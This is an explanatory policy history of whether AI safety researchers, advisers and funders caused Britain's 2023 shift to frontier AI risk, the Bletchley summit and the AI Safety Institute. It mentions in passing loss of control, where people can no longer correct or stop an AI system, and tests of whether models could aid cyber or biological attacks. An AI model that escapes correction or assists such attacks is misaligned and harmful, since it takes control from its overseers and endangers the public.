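# How far the AI safety community caused Britain's turn to frontier AI risk, its AI Safety Institute and the Bletchley Declaration

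## What did Britain change in 2023, and what would count as causing it?

In 2023 the British government moved the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems from the edge of its AI policy to near the centre. In November it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site, and founded the first state institute for testing advanced AI models. This came within a year of the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot with which the American company OpenAI introduced the technology to a mass public. For more than a decade, a fairly small set of researchers, campaigners and donors had argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. By the autumn of 2023 some of them, and others who shared their worries, were advising ministers or running parts of the government's new work on AI. Accounts differ on whether they caused the change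 or were merely present while other forces produced it.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Frontier risk means the risk of severe harm from these models, either through misuse (such as for cyberattacks or biological weapons) or through loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

### The three outcomes

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy) published on 29 March, set out five principles for existing regulators to apply and proposed no new law for the time being. The government chose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The paper mentioned existential risk from artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system as able as people across most intellectual work) only in an explanatory box, as an example of a high-impact,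 low-probability risk. By 26 October Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, was quoting a public statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He called the extreme risks uncertain and unlikely, and he declined to "rush to regulate". The turn to frontier risk therefore changed where the government directed its attention, money and staff, but it did not change the law.

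On 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a non-binding joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also affirmed the importance of fairness, privacy and reducing bias, and agreed to meet again in 2024.

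A day later Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a £100 million body that the government had announced in April under another name and with a different emphasis. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute was to test advanced models, do research on safety, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. Its tests would cover misuse, harm to society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. It is not a regulator, does not certify any model as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

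### Who could take such decisions

Formal authority lay with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and with Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state who ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. A group of special advisers worked for Sunak in his office at 10 Downing Street (No 10). According to *Special advisers*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how British government works, these are political appointees with the status of temporary civil servants. A minister picks them and the prime minister approves each one. They may plan policy, write speeches and meet outside groups, but they may not manage public funds or run the civil service. Their power comes from the minister's trust, and some have more influence than junior ministers. Sunak had 45 in March 2024. An adviser worried about frontier risk could therefore raise the subject with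 the prime minister but could not order anything, and would probably leave little public trace.

A taskforce is harder to define. Keenan, in *A collaborative taskforce can help a government deliver its priorities*, calls it "a slippery term". It usually means a group of officials with limited time to work on a priority that no single department owns, but British practice sets no fixed form or powers for it. The 2023 taskforce copied the Covid-19 Vaccine Taskforce, which, according to the Institute for Government, relied on a high appetite for risk and outside expertise. Ministers can directly appoint an outsider to lead such a body, as they did with Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the AI taskforce and then the institute, held the same type of post. No regulator oversees these appointments. The government promised in July 2023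 to publish yearly lists of them, but none had appeared by the summer of 2024, according to the Institute for Government's *How can ministers bring external support into departments?*. Ministers can therefore bring in a few outsiders quickly, with little record of what they do in the role, which makes influence hard to trace.

### Who belongs to the safety community

The safety community consists of researchers, advocates, funders and officials whose main concern with AI, before 2023 or independently of government, was severe or existential risk. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace it to several overlapping groups, including effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and longtermists, who think the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in present choices. Ahmed and colleagues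 argue that these groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a network with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, whose members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that if AI safety simply means preventing harm from AI, then people who study algorithmic bias or threats to privacy also belong to the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that many who call themselves AI safety researchers do not talk or act as though this were so. This wider definition may have merits for organising a field of research, but it does not help explain why one set of worries rose so fast above the others in 2023, because it covers nearly everyone who had ever advised the government on AI.

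Even the narrow definition has an unclear boundary, because at least three groups of people were close to it. The clearest case is long-standing risk researchers, such as those at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). In the response CSER published to the March white paper, a researcher called the line about existential risk encouraging and looked forward to advising on it.

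Some technologists and investors also sympathised with the AI safety community. Hogarth, whose career was in technology, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Matt Clifford, who advised the government on both the taskforce and the summit, was a start-up investor and chaired a state research agency. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a report by the campaign group The Citizens, records that two founders of the London AI company DeepMind invested in his firm in 2017. His career does not show that existential risk was his main concern before 2023, though he may have been seriously worried about it.

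Safety staff inside AI companies are the hardest to classify, because they share the researchers' fears but are paid by the companies. People also move between these groups. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the taskforce, can be described equally well as a risk researcher or a former company employee. He worked at OpenAI until 2021 and then at the Alignment Research Center, which was helping the government with the summit. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) adds that he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

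The answer depends a good deal on who counts as part of the community. If only the long-standing researchers and their charities count, the community contributed just advice, papers and ideas in 2023, and sympathetic outsiders did much of the visible work on the taskforce and the summit. If company safety staff also count, and perhaps the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who all signed the extinction statement that Sunak quoted, the community looks decisive almost by definition. But that definition no longer separates safety advocates from AI companies.

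The date of classification also matters, because a job someone took years later is weak evidence of what he believed in the spring of 2023. Clifford now describes himself on his website as the head of international affairs at Anthropic, and openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* lists Sunak among the company's people too.

### Whether, when and in what form

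Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given person or group. It can affect whether something happens, when it happens, or what form it takes. Suppose a street lamp fails, a resident phones the council on Monday, and a crew repairs the lamp on Wednesday. If the council never inspects its lamps and nobody else would have phoned, her call decided whether the repair happened. If an inspector would have noticed the fault the following Monday, her call only brought the repair forward by a week. If she also asked for a shade to keep the light out of bedroom windows, and the crew fitted one that no inspector would have thought of, she changed the form of the repair.

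Suppose three neighbours also phone on the same Monday, and any one call is enough to send out the crew. Without the resident's call, the lamp would still be working on Wednesday, though the council may thank her in its newsletter. The repair is overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each sufficient, so removing one would not change the outcome.

Claims about Britain in 2023 often confuse the three forms. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) notes that a House of Lords committee proposed a global AI summit in London in 2018, to discuss the ethical deployment of AI. The same committee considered superintelligent machines a distraction from more mundane risks. So the idea of a British AI summit did not depend on the safety community, though a summit devoted to frontier risk might have. The paper also describes many possible causes: the public success of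 ChatGPT, a weak economy and a government hungry for growth, a wish for a global role after Brexit, the open letters, and the advice of company heads. Several of these look sufficient for some government response to AI in 2023, but it is much less clear that any of them alone was sufficient for this one. Britain's decision to act may therefore have been overdetermined even if the form of its response was not.

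Credit is also hard to divide when two causes were both necessary. Removing either one would have prevented the outcome, so each can be credited with all of it, and the shares need not add up to 100 per cent. If the institute needed both the shock of ChatGPT and people who already knew how to test models for dangerous abilities, it makes no sense to say that one contributed 60 per cent and the other 40.

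Any counterfactual also depends on how much of the AI safety community is assumed to be missing. If a single adviser had been absent in April 2023, a colleague with similar views might have filled the gap. Without the whole community from the early 2010s onwards, there would have been no open letters, much of the vocabulary would have been missing, and possibly so would the white paper's passing mention of existential risk. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit that meant to build powerful AI for the benefit of humanity, might not have existed either, nor might ChatGPT. An estimate of the community's influence means little unless it is clear which of these cases it assumes.

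*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) lists conditions under which expert networks tend to persuade governments: they have access to top decision-makers, they are credible, their aims fit the norms of existing institutions, and they arrive early, while the terms of the debate are still open. The safety community of 2023 met most of these conditions reasonably well. That makes its influence more plausible but doesn't establish it, because plenty of people with access change nothing, and some get access because a minister has already made up his mind and wants the support of people who agree.

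### What the evidence is like

Official texts show what the government committed to and when. They reveal less about motive, because officials write them to make a decision look considered and successful. The UK government's press release of 2 November, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, cites "two days of praise" for the taskforce and carries endorsements from executives of seven technology companies, including Meta and Amazon, but none from a safety charity or a centre for existential-risk research. These endorsements are poor evidence of influence, since they would imply that Meta helped to found the institute and that the Cambridge researchers had no part in it. Stated reasons need similar care. In his October speech, Sunak justified action by saying that the biggest developers were themselves giving warnings. Those warnings may well have moved him, but he could have cited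 them even if something else had, because they were the reason most likely to persuade a sceptical audience.

Dates are firmer evidence, but they are much better at ruling out a cause than at establishing one. The extinction statement of 30 May cannot explain a white paper published on 29 March. But in the spring of 2023 letters, meetings and announcements came within weeks of one another, so close timing is weak evidence that one led to another.

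Insiders know things that no document records, but they also have reputations to protect. After the summit Clifford told a House of Commons committee that the organisers had taken a broad view of safety that included bias and discrimination. He was well placed to know, but he was also defending his own work. Journalism based on participants' memories has the same problem. *Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) reconstructs Sunak's meeting with three company heads in May 2023 down to who sat on which side of the table, but that detail does not make the account certain. Profiles are more inclined to centre events on one person. A 2024 profile in TIME credits Clifford with helping to design the taskforce and leading the summit negotiations. It also dates deals between "the institute" and AI developers to June 2023, five months before the institute existed.

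Press investigations look for undisclosed ties and often find real ones, such as the investments and grants above. Their vocabulary shows their slant. The Citizens put "cronyism" in the title, and Byline Times called Christiano an "EA evangelist", where EA stands for effective altruism. A shared investor or an old grant shows that two people could easily have talked, but it takes other evidence to show what they said and whether a minister acted on it.

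Organisations' claims about their own influence have a more obvious bias, since charities that rely on donations benefit from reporting successes. Some groups have a reason to keep quiet instead, because they may lose access to ministers if they boast of influencing them. Documents written before the outcome are better evidence than claims made afterwards. *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, records what one safety group told the science and technology department in the consultation on the white paper, and it can be compared with what the government later did. A match is most convincing when the request was specific and nobody else was making it.

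Scholars also have reasons to exaggerate the safety community's influence. Ritchie and colleagues wrote their history at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which is part of that community, though they discuss ChatGPT, economic policy and the companies at length. Critics have a reason to exaggerate too, because a small group with power over government is a better target than one that ministers ignored. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues for the "outsized policy sway" of a relatively small group, but Ahmed and colleagues analysed four sites outside government: online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

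## Which safety advocates and advisers had access to the government?

People who feared advanced AI had worked in Britain, mostly at Oxford and Cambridge, for years before ministers took much notice of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and in 2014 he published *Superintelligence*, about how machines more intelligent than people might escape human control. CSER opened at Cambridge in 2012. Ritchie and colleagues date British concern about catastrophic AI risk to about 2012, when companies such as DeepMind began to produce impressive results. They also note that the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking warned in 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

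Politicians heard these warnings but made policy about other things. In its 2016 report on AI, the House of Commons science committee worried about biased algorithms and wanted further study before any regulation. In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". According to Ritchie and colleagues, no policy immediately followed.

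Two organisations tried to turn the worry into advice that officials could use. One, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has worked on the subject since 2016 and left Oxford University to become a separate body in 2021. The other, the think tank CLTR, was co-founded by Angus Mercer, who had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and a speechwriter for its secretary of state, according to *Angus Mercer* by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). *Future Proof*, CLTR's 2021 report on extreme risks, had eleven authors, including Mercer, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, Haydn Belfield of CSER, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung, who later helped to run the AI Safety Institute. CLTR, CSER and GovAI also published a joint response with OpenAI to the government's review of Britain's computing needs, according to CSER.

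### The sentence in the 2021 strategy

Their ideas first appear clearly in British policy in the *National AI Strategy*, which the government published on 22 September 2021. In it, the government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. A "non-aligned" system is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. This statement opens a short passage on risk and safety near the end of a document that is mostly about investment, skills and growth.

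The government attached two promises to it. The Office for AI, which coordinated AI policy across departments, would assess long-term risks and, as part of that work, examine how much technical expertise the government had. Officials would also work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to prevent catastrophic risks. The timetable listed this second task under actions for "12 months and beyond".

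It is hard to establish who got the sentence into the strategy. The government thanked its AI Council, a panel of experts from industry, universities and the public sector, for its January 2021 recommendations and for a survey of people in the field, but it did not thank any safety organisation. Its footnotes cited *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under control by the American-based computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a 2016 magazine article on existential risk. Supporters of CLTR later credited *Future Proof*, which had come out about three months before the strategy. The timing fits, but an official who had read Russell's book could have written the same thing. "Non-aligned" is safety researchers' vocabulary, and a civil servant who had never met their work is unlikely to have chosen it. This is good evidence that the community's ideas had reached somebody in central government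 more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

It is much weaker evidence of power. The white paper on regulation that the strategy promised for early 2022 appeared in March 2023, with existential risk in an explanatory box. Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) that when he arrived in June, almost two years after the government promised to examine its own expertise, the science and technology department employed about 1,500 civil servants, of whom one was a frontier AI researcher.

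### Six people and when they arrived

Nitarshan Rajkumar had been a software engineer at start-ups in San Francisco and an AI researcher at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and was taking a doctorate at Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar*. Donelan recruited him and he became her senior policy adviser. By Hogarth's account, he paused the doctorate to join her department in April 2023. Hogarth wrote in September that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on frontier safety. This carries more weight than the usual praise of a colleague, because Hogarth wrote it two months before the summit, when there was no success yet to share credit for. But his next sentence was "We need more Nitarshans!", and he was recruiting at the time.

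Rajkumar's start date is uncertain. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*, which covered his departure in August 2024, describes two years of work for the department and its predecessor. Rajkumar himself wrote of "two years spent creating" the institute, the summit and a national computing resource for researchers. That would mean he started in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT and before Donelan's department existed, whereas a start in April 2023 would make it sixteen months. He may have rounded up, or he may have had an earlier and smaller role. He could have worked on the white paper if he was there in 2022, but not if he arrived in April 2023. He was an AI researcher before entering government, and neither the biography nor Hogarth's account shows whether extreme risk was already his main concern.

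Matt Clifford took a sabbatical from his investment firm to work for Sunak. By September he was vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and Sunak's joint representative for the summit. If TIME is right that he helped to design the taskforce, ministers were listening to him by the spring. He counts as part of the safety community only if it is defined broadly enough to include sympathetic investors.

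Henry de Zoete came from Conservative politics. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he was special adviser to the education secretary Michael Gove between 2010 and 2013, and later digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit. In both jobs he worked closely with Dominic Cummings, later Johnson's chief adviser. He then co-founded a company that switched households to cheaper energy deals, sold it in 2019 and invested in more than a hundred start-ups. From 2020 he sat on the board of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The UK government's *Henry De Zoete* credits him with leading the work on both the institute and the summit as Sunak's AI adviser from 2023 to 2024, but does not give the month he started.

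Nothing in that career points to an earlier concern with existential risk. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* shows that he joined an AI governance group at Oxford only after leaving Downing Street in July 2024. Unlike the researchers, he had more than ten years of working relationships with the people who ran Conservative governments. His AI post was a civil service job, so he would not appear in the government's published lists of special advisers.

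Ian Hogarth was already worried about AI when he took over the taskforce in June 2023, reporting to both Sunak and Donelan. In March he had signed the letter calling for a pause. Ministers presumably knew about the letter when they chose him, so his appointment was partly a result of the turn to frontier risk as well as a cause of what followed. If the government had still been thinking mainly about growth, it could have picked one of the many technology investors who had not signed the letter.

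Jade Leung fits two definitions at once. She took a doctorate in AI governance at Oxford, spent almost three years as GovAI's head of research and partnerships, and joined OpenAI in 2021, where she rose to lead its governance work, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to prime minister* (2025). In October 2023 she left for the government at a large cut in pay, Perrigo reports, and became the institute's chief technology officer. There she hired staff and oversaw the design of tests for whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. She is the plainest case of someone moving from the British safety groups through a company into the state, but she arrived only weeks before the summit. Any influence she had on the decision to hold one came from outside government, through her writing or through OpenAI. (The AI Security Institute now lists de Zoete as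 its director and Leung as its vice-chair.)

Geoffrey Irving joined the institute later still, in April 2024, and is now its chief scientist. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving writes that progress on safety seemed too slow compared with progress in AI, and that commercial pressure pushed companies towards speed. He was also uneasy about doing safety research in a company when the same research could speed up AI as a whole. He belongs to the safety community under any definition that includes company staff. He had no part in founding the institute, but he changed its work. Most of its technical staff were testing models when he arrived, and he added research on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough.

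### What the critics found

In September 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, which tied the prime minister's change of direction to effective altruism. The Citizens cited her article in a report the following month, in which they blamed "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" for the summit's agenda and looked for links in the careers and finances of four people on or around the taskforce.

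When Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Paul Christiano was reportedly living with Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center. The two DeepMind founders who had backed Clifford's firm in 2017 also invested when it raised £130 million in 2022. Since 2016 Google had given or promised about $10 million to Mila, the institute of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who sat on the taskforce's advisory board. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher who helped the taskforce plan its research, had received about $2.3 million from Open Philanthropy and other funders close to effective altruism.

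These links support different conclusions. The grants to Krueger are fairly good evidence that he belonged to the safety community before 2023, since funders who worry about AI risk do not usually give such sums to people who don't share that worry. They don't explain why the government chose him. Google's money does little to explain Bengio's warnings about AI, because it began to arrive years before he made them. The investment in Clifford's firm gave him a reason to stay on good terms with DeepMind's founders, but that is evidence of companies' influence and hardly any of safety advocates' influence. A company that wants to sell AI and a charity that wants to slow it down would often give a minister opposite advice, although The Citizens attributes all of this to one combined influence.

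The Citizens' choice of people is a bigger weakness. The taskforce's first advisory board had seven members, and The Citizens examined only three. They left out the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. The board therefore had as many security officials as members The Citizens thought suspect. They also didn't mention Rajkumar or de Zoete, who were much closer to ministers than Krueger was. The government announced the board on 7 September, about three months after it announced the summit, so membership of the board cannot explain why Sunak decided to hold the summit, although Christiano or Bengio could have influenced him earlier by other routes.

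### Claims of credit, and who paid

Safety organisations claim less influence than their critics attribute to them. In its *Annual Report 2023*, GovAI called itself "exceptionally well-positioned" to contribute to the summit and the institute. It listed memos for officials, staff on loan to the science and technology department, a blog post on what the summit should achieve, remarks at the summit, and former fellows who had taken jobs at the institute. GovAI does not claim to have caused the summit or the institute, though it had an incentive to claim more if it plausibly could. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that policymakers had woken up to AI "quite abruptly" and that GovAI had spent years preparing for such a moment. He describes influence on the form of the government's response, while the decision to respond came from elsewhere.

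Rajkumar "co-founded" the institute according to his Oxford biography, de Zoete led its establishment according to the government, and TIME puts Clifford at its origin. These accounts can all be true, and they help show who was involved. They do not show whether the institute would have come about if any one of the three had been absent.

Most of Open Philanthropy's funding for GovAI arrived during or after Britain's turn to frontier AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $450,000 in 2020 and later just over $2.5 million to build up the field, a grant that a notice copied by the Longterm Wiki dates to December 2021. Its next large grant, of $3 million, came in May 2023, according to Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for the Governance of AI* lists almost $10 million in grants from that month to February 2025, more than three times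 as much as in the earlier years. The total for all years therefore overstates the funding that could have influenced the 2023 policy, because a good deal of it came too late.

CLTR shows the same pattern with different donors. EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* records more than $2.8 million by June 2022 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who co-founded CSER, largely finances that fund. Not all of CLTR's backers came from the AI safety world, as it also reported over £1 million from a private foundation that mostly does impact investing and makes grants for poorer countries. The £4 million grant listed in Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* came later, in August 2024. Open Philanthropy has also funded AI work at better-known institutions. For example, it gave the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think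 tank, $636,000 over two years for papers, round tables and policy briefings.

Early money from a few donors mostly paid for people. GovAI used part of its income to bring 12 newcomers to Oxford for three months of research in 2022 and 24 in 2023, and some later took government jobs. When ministers suddenly wanted staff who understood frontier risk, a good share of the candidates had trained at organisations these donors supported. That training may have mattered more than any single memo, though only once the government was hiring.

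### Who was there in time

The government announced the taskforce in April 2023, Sunak met the heads of three AI companies in May, and he announced the summit in June. To have influenced these steps from inside, a person had to be advising ministers by about May. Rajkumar was, whichever of his two possible start dates is correct. Clifford was too, if he helped design the taskforce. De Zoete sat on the Cabinet Office board, but that is a general supervisory role, and it is unclear whether his AI post began before or after the decisions. Hogarth joined in June, too late to have helped create the taskforce from inside but early enough to change what it did.

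Ollie Ilott probably saw more of Sunak that spring than any of them. He ran the domestic private office, the civil servants who handle the prime minister's papers and meetings on home affairs, and by September he had moved to direct the taskforce. Before that he had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and worked on Brexit. Hogarth praised his ability to build teams and mentioned no background in AI.

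The people whose main concern had long been severe risk took their government posts after Sunak's shift in the spring. Christiano and Krueger had joined by September, Leung joined in October and Irving the following April. If the long-standing community influenced Sunak in the spring, it did so mostly from outside the government, through papers, open letters and conversations, or through the few insiders who had adopted its ideas. CLTR's written advice on the white paper can only have reached officials after 29 March, and GovAI does not say in which months it wrote its memos or lent staff.

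## What turned Rishi Sunak towards frontier risk in spring 2023?

Between 29 March and 7 June 2023 the British government went from mentioning existential risk in an explanatory box to calling an international summit on the dangers of AI. Those ten weeks are the best place to look for a cause, because the main explanations imply different orders of events. If advisers had already made the government receptive, there should be signs of concern inside it before the loudest public warnings. If the heads of AI companies persuaded Sunak, his concern should date from his meetings with them. If public alarm made him act, he should have done so after the open letters. And if he was already inclined to worry, he should have acted before anyone pressed him.

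### The white paper and the pause letter

Donelan's department published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March. In her foreword she listed physical harm, threats to national security and damage to mental health among the possible risks, and warned that legislating too early would burden businesses. The government's examples were a chatbot that recommends a harmful activity, biased credit scoring, deepfake pornography and phishing emails. It mentioned existential risk in a box about a proposed central team that would track AI risks across the economy, and added there that its approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk". Officials therefore listed severe risk as something to monitor but gave it no special priority.

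The white paper is a reliable record of agreed policy, but less so of what Sunak thought that day. It built on a 2022 policy paper that more than 130 organisations and individuals had commented on. After that much consultation, a text can easily lag behind the views of the people in charge.

On the same day, Bengio signed the open letter calling for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The Future of Life Institute, an American charity that campaigns on catastrophic risks, organised the letter. It came too late to affect the white paper, but it may have affected what happened next. Dragos Tudorache, who was helping to steer the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, said in October that Sunak had begun sounding the alarm in earnest only after the letter. Until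 then, he said, everyone in Britain had been "asleep at the wheel". ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) reports his remarks. Tudorache favoured a much stricter approach than Britain's and had little reason to be generous. He could see from Brussels when British ministers started talking about danger, but he was poorly placed to know why.

The letter was also a clumsy way to put pressure on a government. Some of the signatures were fake, and some researchers whose work it cited disagreed with it. Sunak never adopted its demand for a pause.

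### Hogarth's essay

Ian Hogarth, who had signed the letter, described these problems with it in a long essay for the Financial Times. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) recommended the essay on 14 April. By his own account, a dinner in London in February prompted him to write it. When asked how far away artificial general intelligence was, one guest replied, "It's possible from now onwards." Hogarth went home, thought about his four-year-old, and grew angry that a few private companies were taking decisions that might affect everyone alive.

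The full text survives as Today in the Markets' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. In it, Hogarth wrote that in 2021 he and a colleague had found that fewer than 100 researchers at the leading AI companies were working on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. He suggested making it illegal to try to build "God-like AI" outside a sealed, highly secure facility. He believed that many people at the companies would "sincerely welcome governments stepping in". He also disclosed that he had invested in Anthropic.

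Ministers announced the taskforce on 24 April, about ten days after Hogarth's essay appeared. An essay could not have produced a £100 million programme that quickly, and Clifford and others must have started designing it earlier. The government also never adopted the sealed facility or the ban. The essay probably mattered more in June, when ministers needed a chairman. By then the taskforce was to "lead vital AI safety research" (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*), and Hogarth had recently written in the Financial Times about how frightened he was.

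### Who arranged the May meeting?

On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their visit is an alternative explanation to adviser influence if they came on their own initiative, but it is partly an example of that influence if an adviser brought them in.

The most detailed account of how such a briefing came about was published three years after the events. In *The silent coup*, an investigation for the New Statesman magazine, Dunn (2026) reports that when Henry de Zoete arrived in No 10, he went to see Simon Case, the head of the civil service. He told Case about a recent visit to the White House by executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who had admitted that they could not fully explain their own models' behaviour or say how dangerous the models might be. De Zoete then arranged for the British government to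 hear the same briefing. Dunn describes de Zoete as thrilled by the technology's potential but concerned about its power, and says he had worked with Altman in Silicon Valley.

Dunn interviewed Case, who received the warning, so the story may come directly from him. Case had no obvious reason to exaggerate de Zoete's part in it. The dates are less certain, because Dunn has de Zoete arriving in Downing Street in 2022, whereas the UK government dates his post as AI adviser from 2023. Both could be partly right. Trendall reports that de Zoete had sat on the Cabinet Office board since 2020, so he could have approached Case before he had the job. De Zoete may have meant the White House visit of 4 May 2023, when Vice-President Kamala Harris publicly received Altman and Amodei. If so, he had less than three weeks to set up the Downing Street meeting. If he meant an earlier and more private visit,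 he may have been working on this for months.

Dunn also writes that Altman met Sunak "in early 2023" and played him a convincing fake of Sunak's own voice. This could have been a separate meeting or a loosely dated memory of the one in May. If it happened in January or February, a company head had met the prime minister before the white paper came out.

Sunak's contacts with Anthropic are better documented. In 2025 he sought advice on taking a paid post with the company from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which vetted former ministers' proposed jobs. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) records that he had no one-to-one meetings with Anthropic as prime minister, which the Cabinet Office confirmed, and that he met Amodei in the group discussion in May. Anthropic therefore had no private meeting with Sunak before 24 May, though its staff could have talked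 to his advisers.

At least one warning reached the government without de Zoete's involvement. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies today's AI, told the Cabinet Office minister Alex Burghart that superintelligence carried huge risks. Dunn places this shortly after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Someone who was present recalled that Hinton was most concerned about persuasion. Hinton reportedly said that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the US Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligence might get people to do. If Dunn's date is right, a minister heard this warning months before the white paper, which still gave severe risk only a few lines.

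De Zoete's part makes the May meeting a channel for adviser influence only in a limited sense. He passed on a warning that the companies were already giving in Washington, and he wasn't the only person who could have made the introduction. Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies and believed he could bridge the gap between them and the government, according to TIME. Companies that had sent executives to the White House would probably have come to Downing Street anyway, though perhaps later.

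### What happened on 24 May

The official record is a joint statement by Sunak and his visitors, which No 10 issued the same day. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Chloe Smith, covering Donelan's maternity leave, also attended. The statement is good evidence of who was there and what both sides were willing to say in public. The phrase "existential threats" marked a change, because eight weeks earlier it would have looked out of place in anything issued in the prime minister's name.

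Most of the statement was more conventional. Sunak still defended the white paper as an "agile response" and talked about using AI to improve public services. The company heads agreed to work with the taskforce. Nobody mentioned a summit or testing models before release, and the text doesn't show who raised the existential threats.

The best source on that last point is Perrigo's TIME article *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which relies on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. Perrigo writes that the conversation began politely with opportunities for the British economy. Sunak then surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to a summit in November and got each of them to agree to let the government test new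 models before release.

One problem with this account is that the declaration came out on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have heard about the text in advance, since organisers collect signatures before they publish. But it is at least as likely that the two sources, speaking long afterwards, confused the meeting with later events. They may have made the same sort of mistake about the invitation to a summit, which the government had not yet announced. The claim that Sunak brought up the risks himself is easier to believe, since people tend to remember being surprised by a prime minister.

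The government had announced the taskforce a month before this meeting, so the Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, oversimplifies when it traces the institute's origin to the meeting. In Perrigo's more careful account, the taskforce already existed and the meeting gave it a promise of access to models. Sunak told the New York Times that his visitors had warned him that AI was improving ever faster and would greatly affect work, security and the running of the state. He added that the pace "was surprising even to them". By the time of the interview he was an adviser to Anthropic, with his fees going to a charity that he and his wife had set up, and his account makes the company heads look candid and himself attentive. It doesn't establish whether he was already worried before they arrived.

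### From the meeting to the summit

On 26 May the Guardian reported that No 10 already thought its white paper outdated. Such reports usually rest on anonymous briefing, so they are better evidence of what somebody in government wanted people to believe than of a settled decision. On the same day Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, in Darlington. The UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) begins with thanks for Google's role in British technology and a conversation about opportunities for growth. Sunak had become worried about risk but was still hopeful about the industry.

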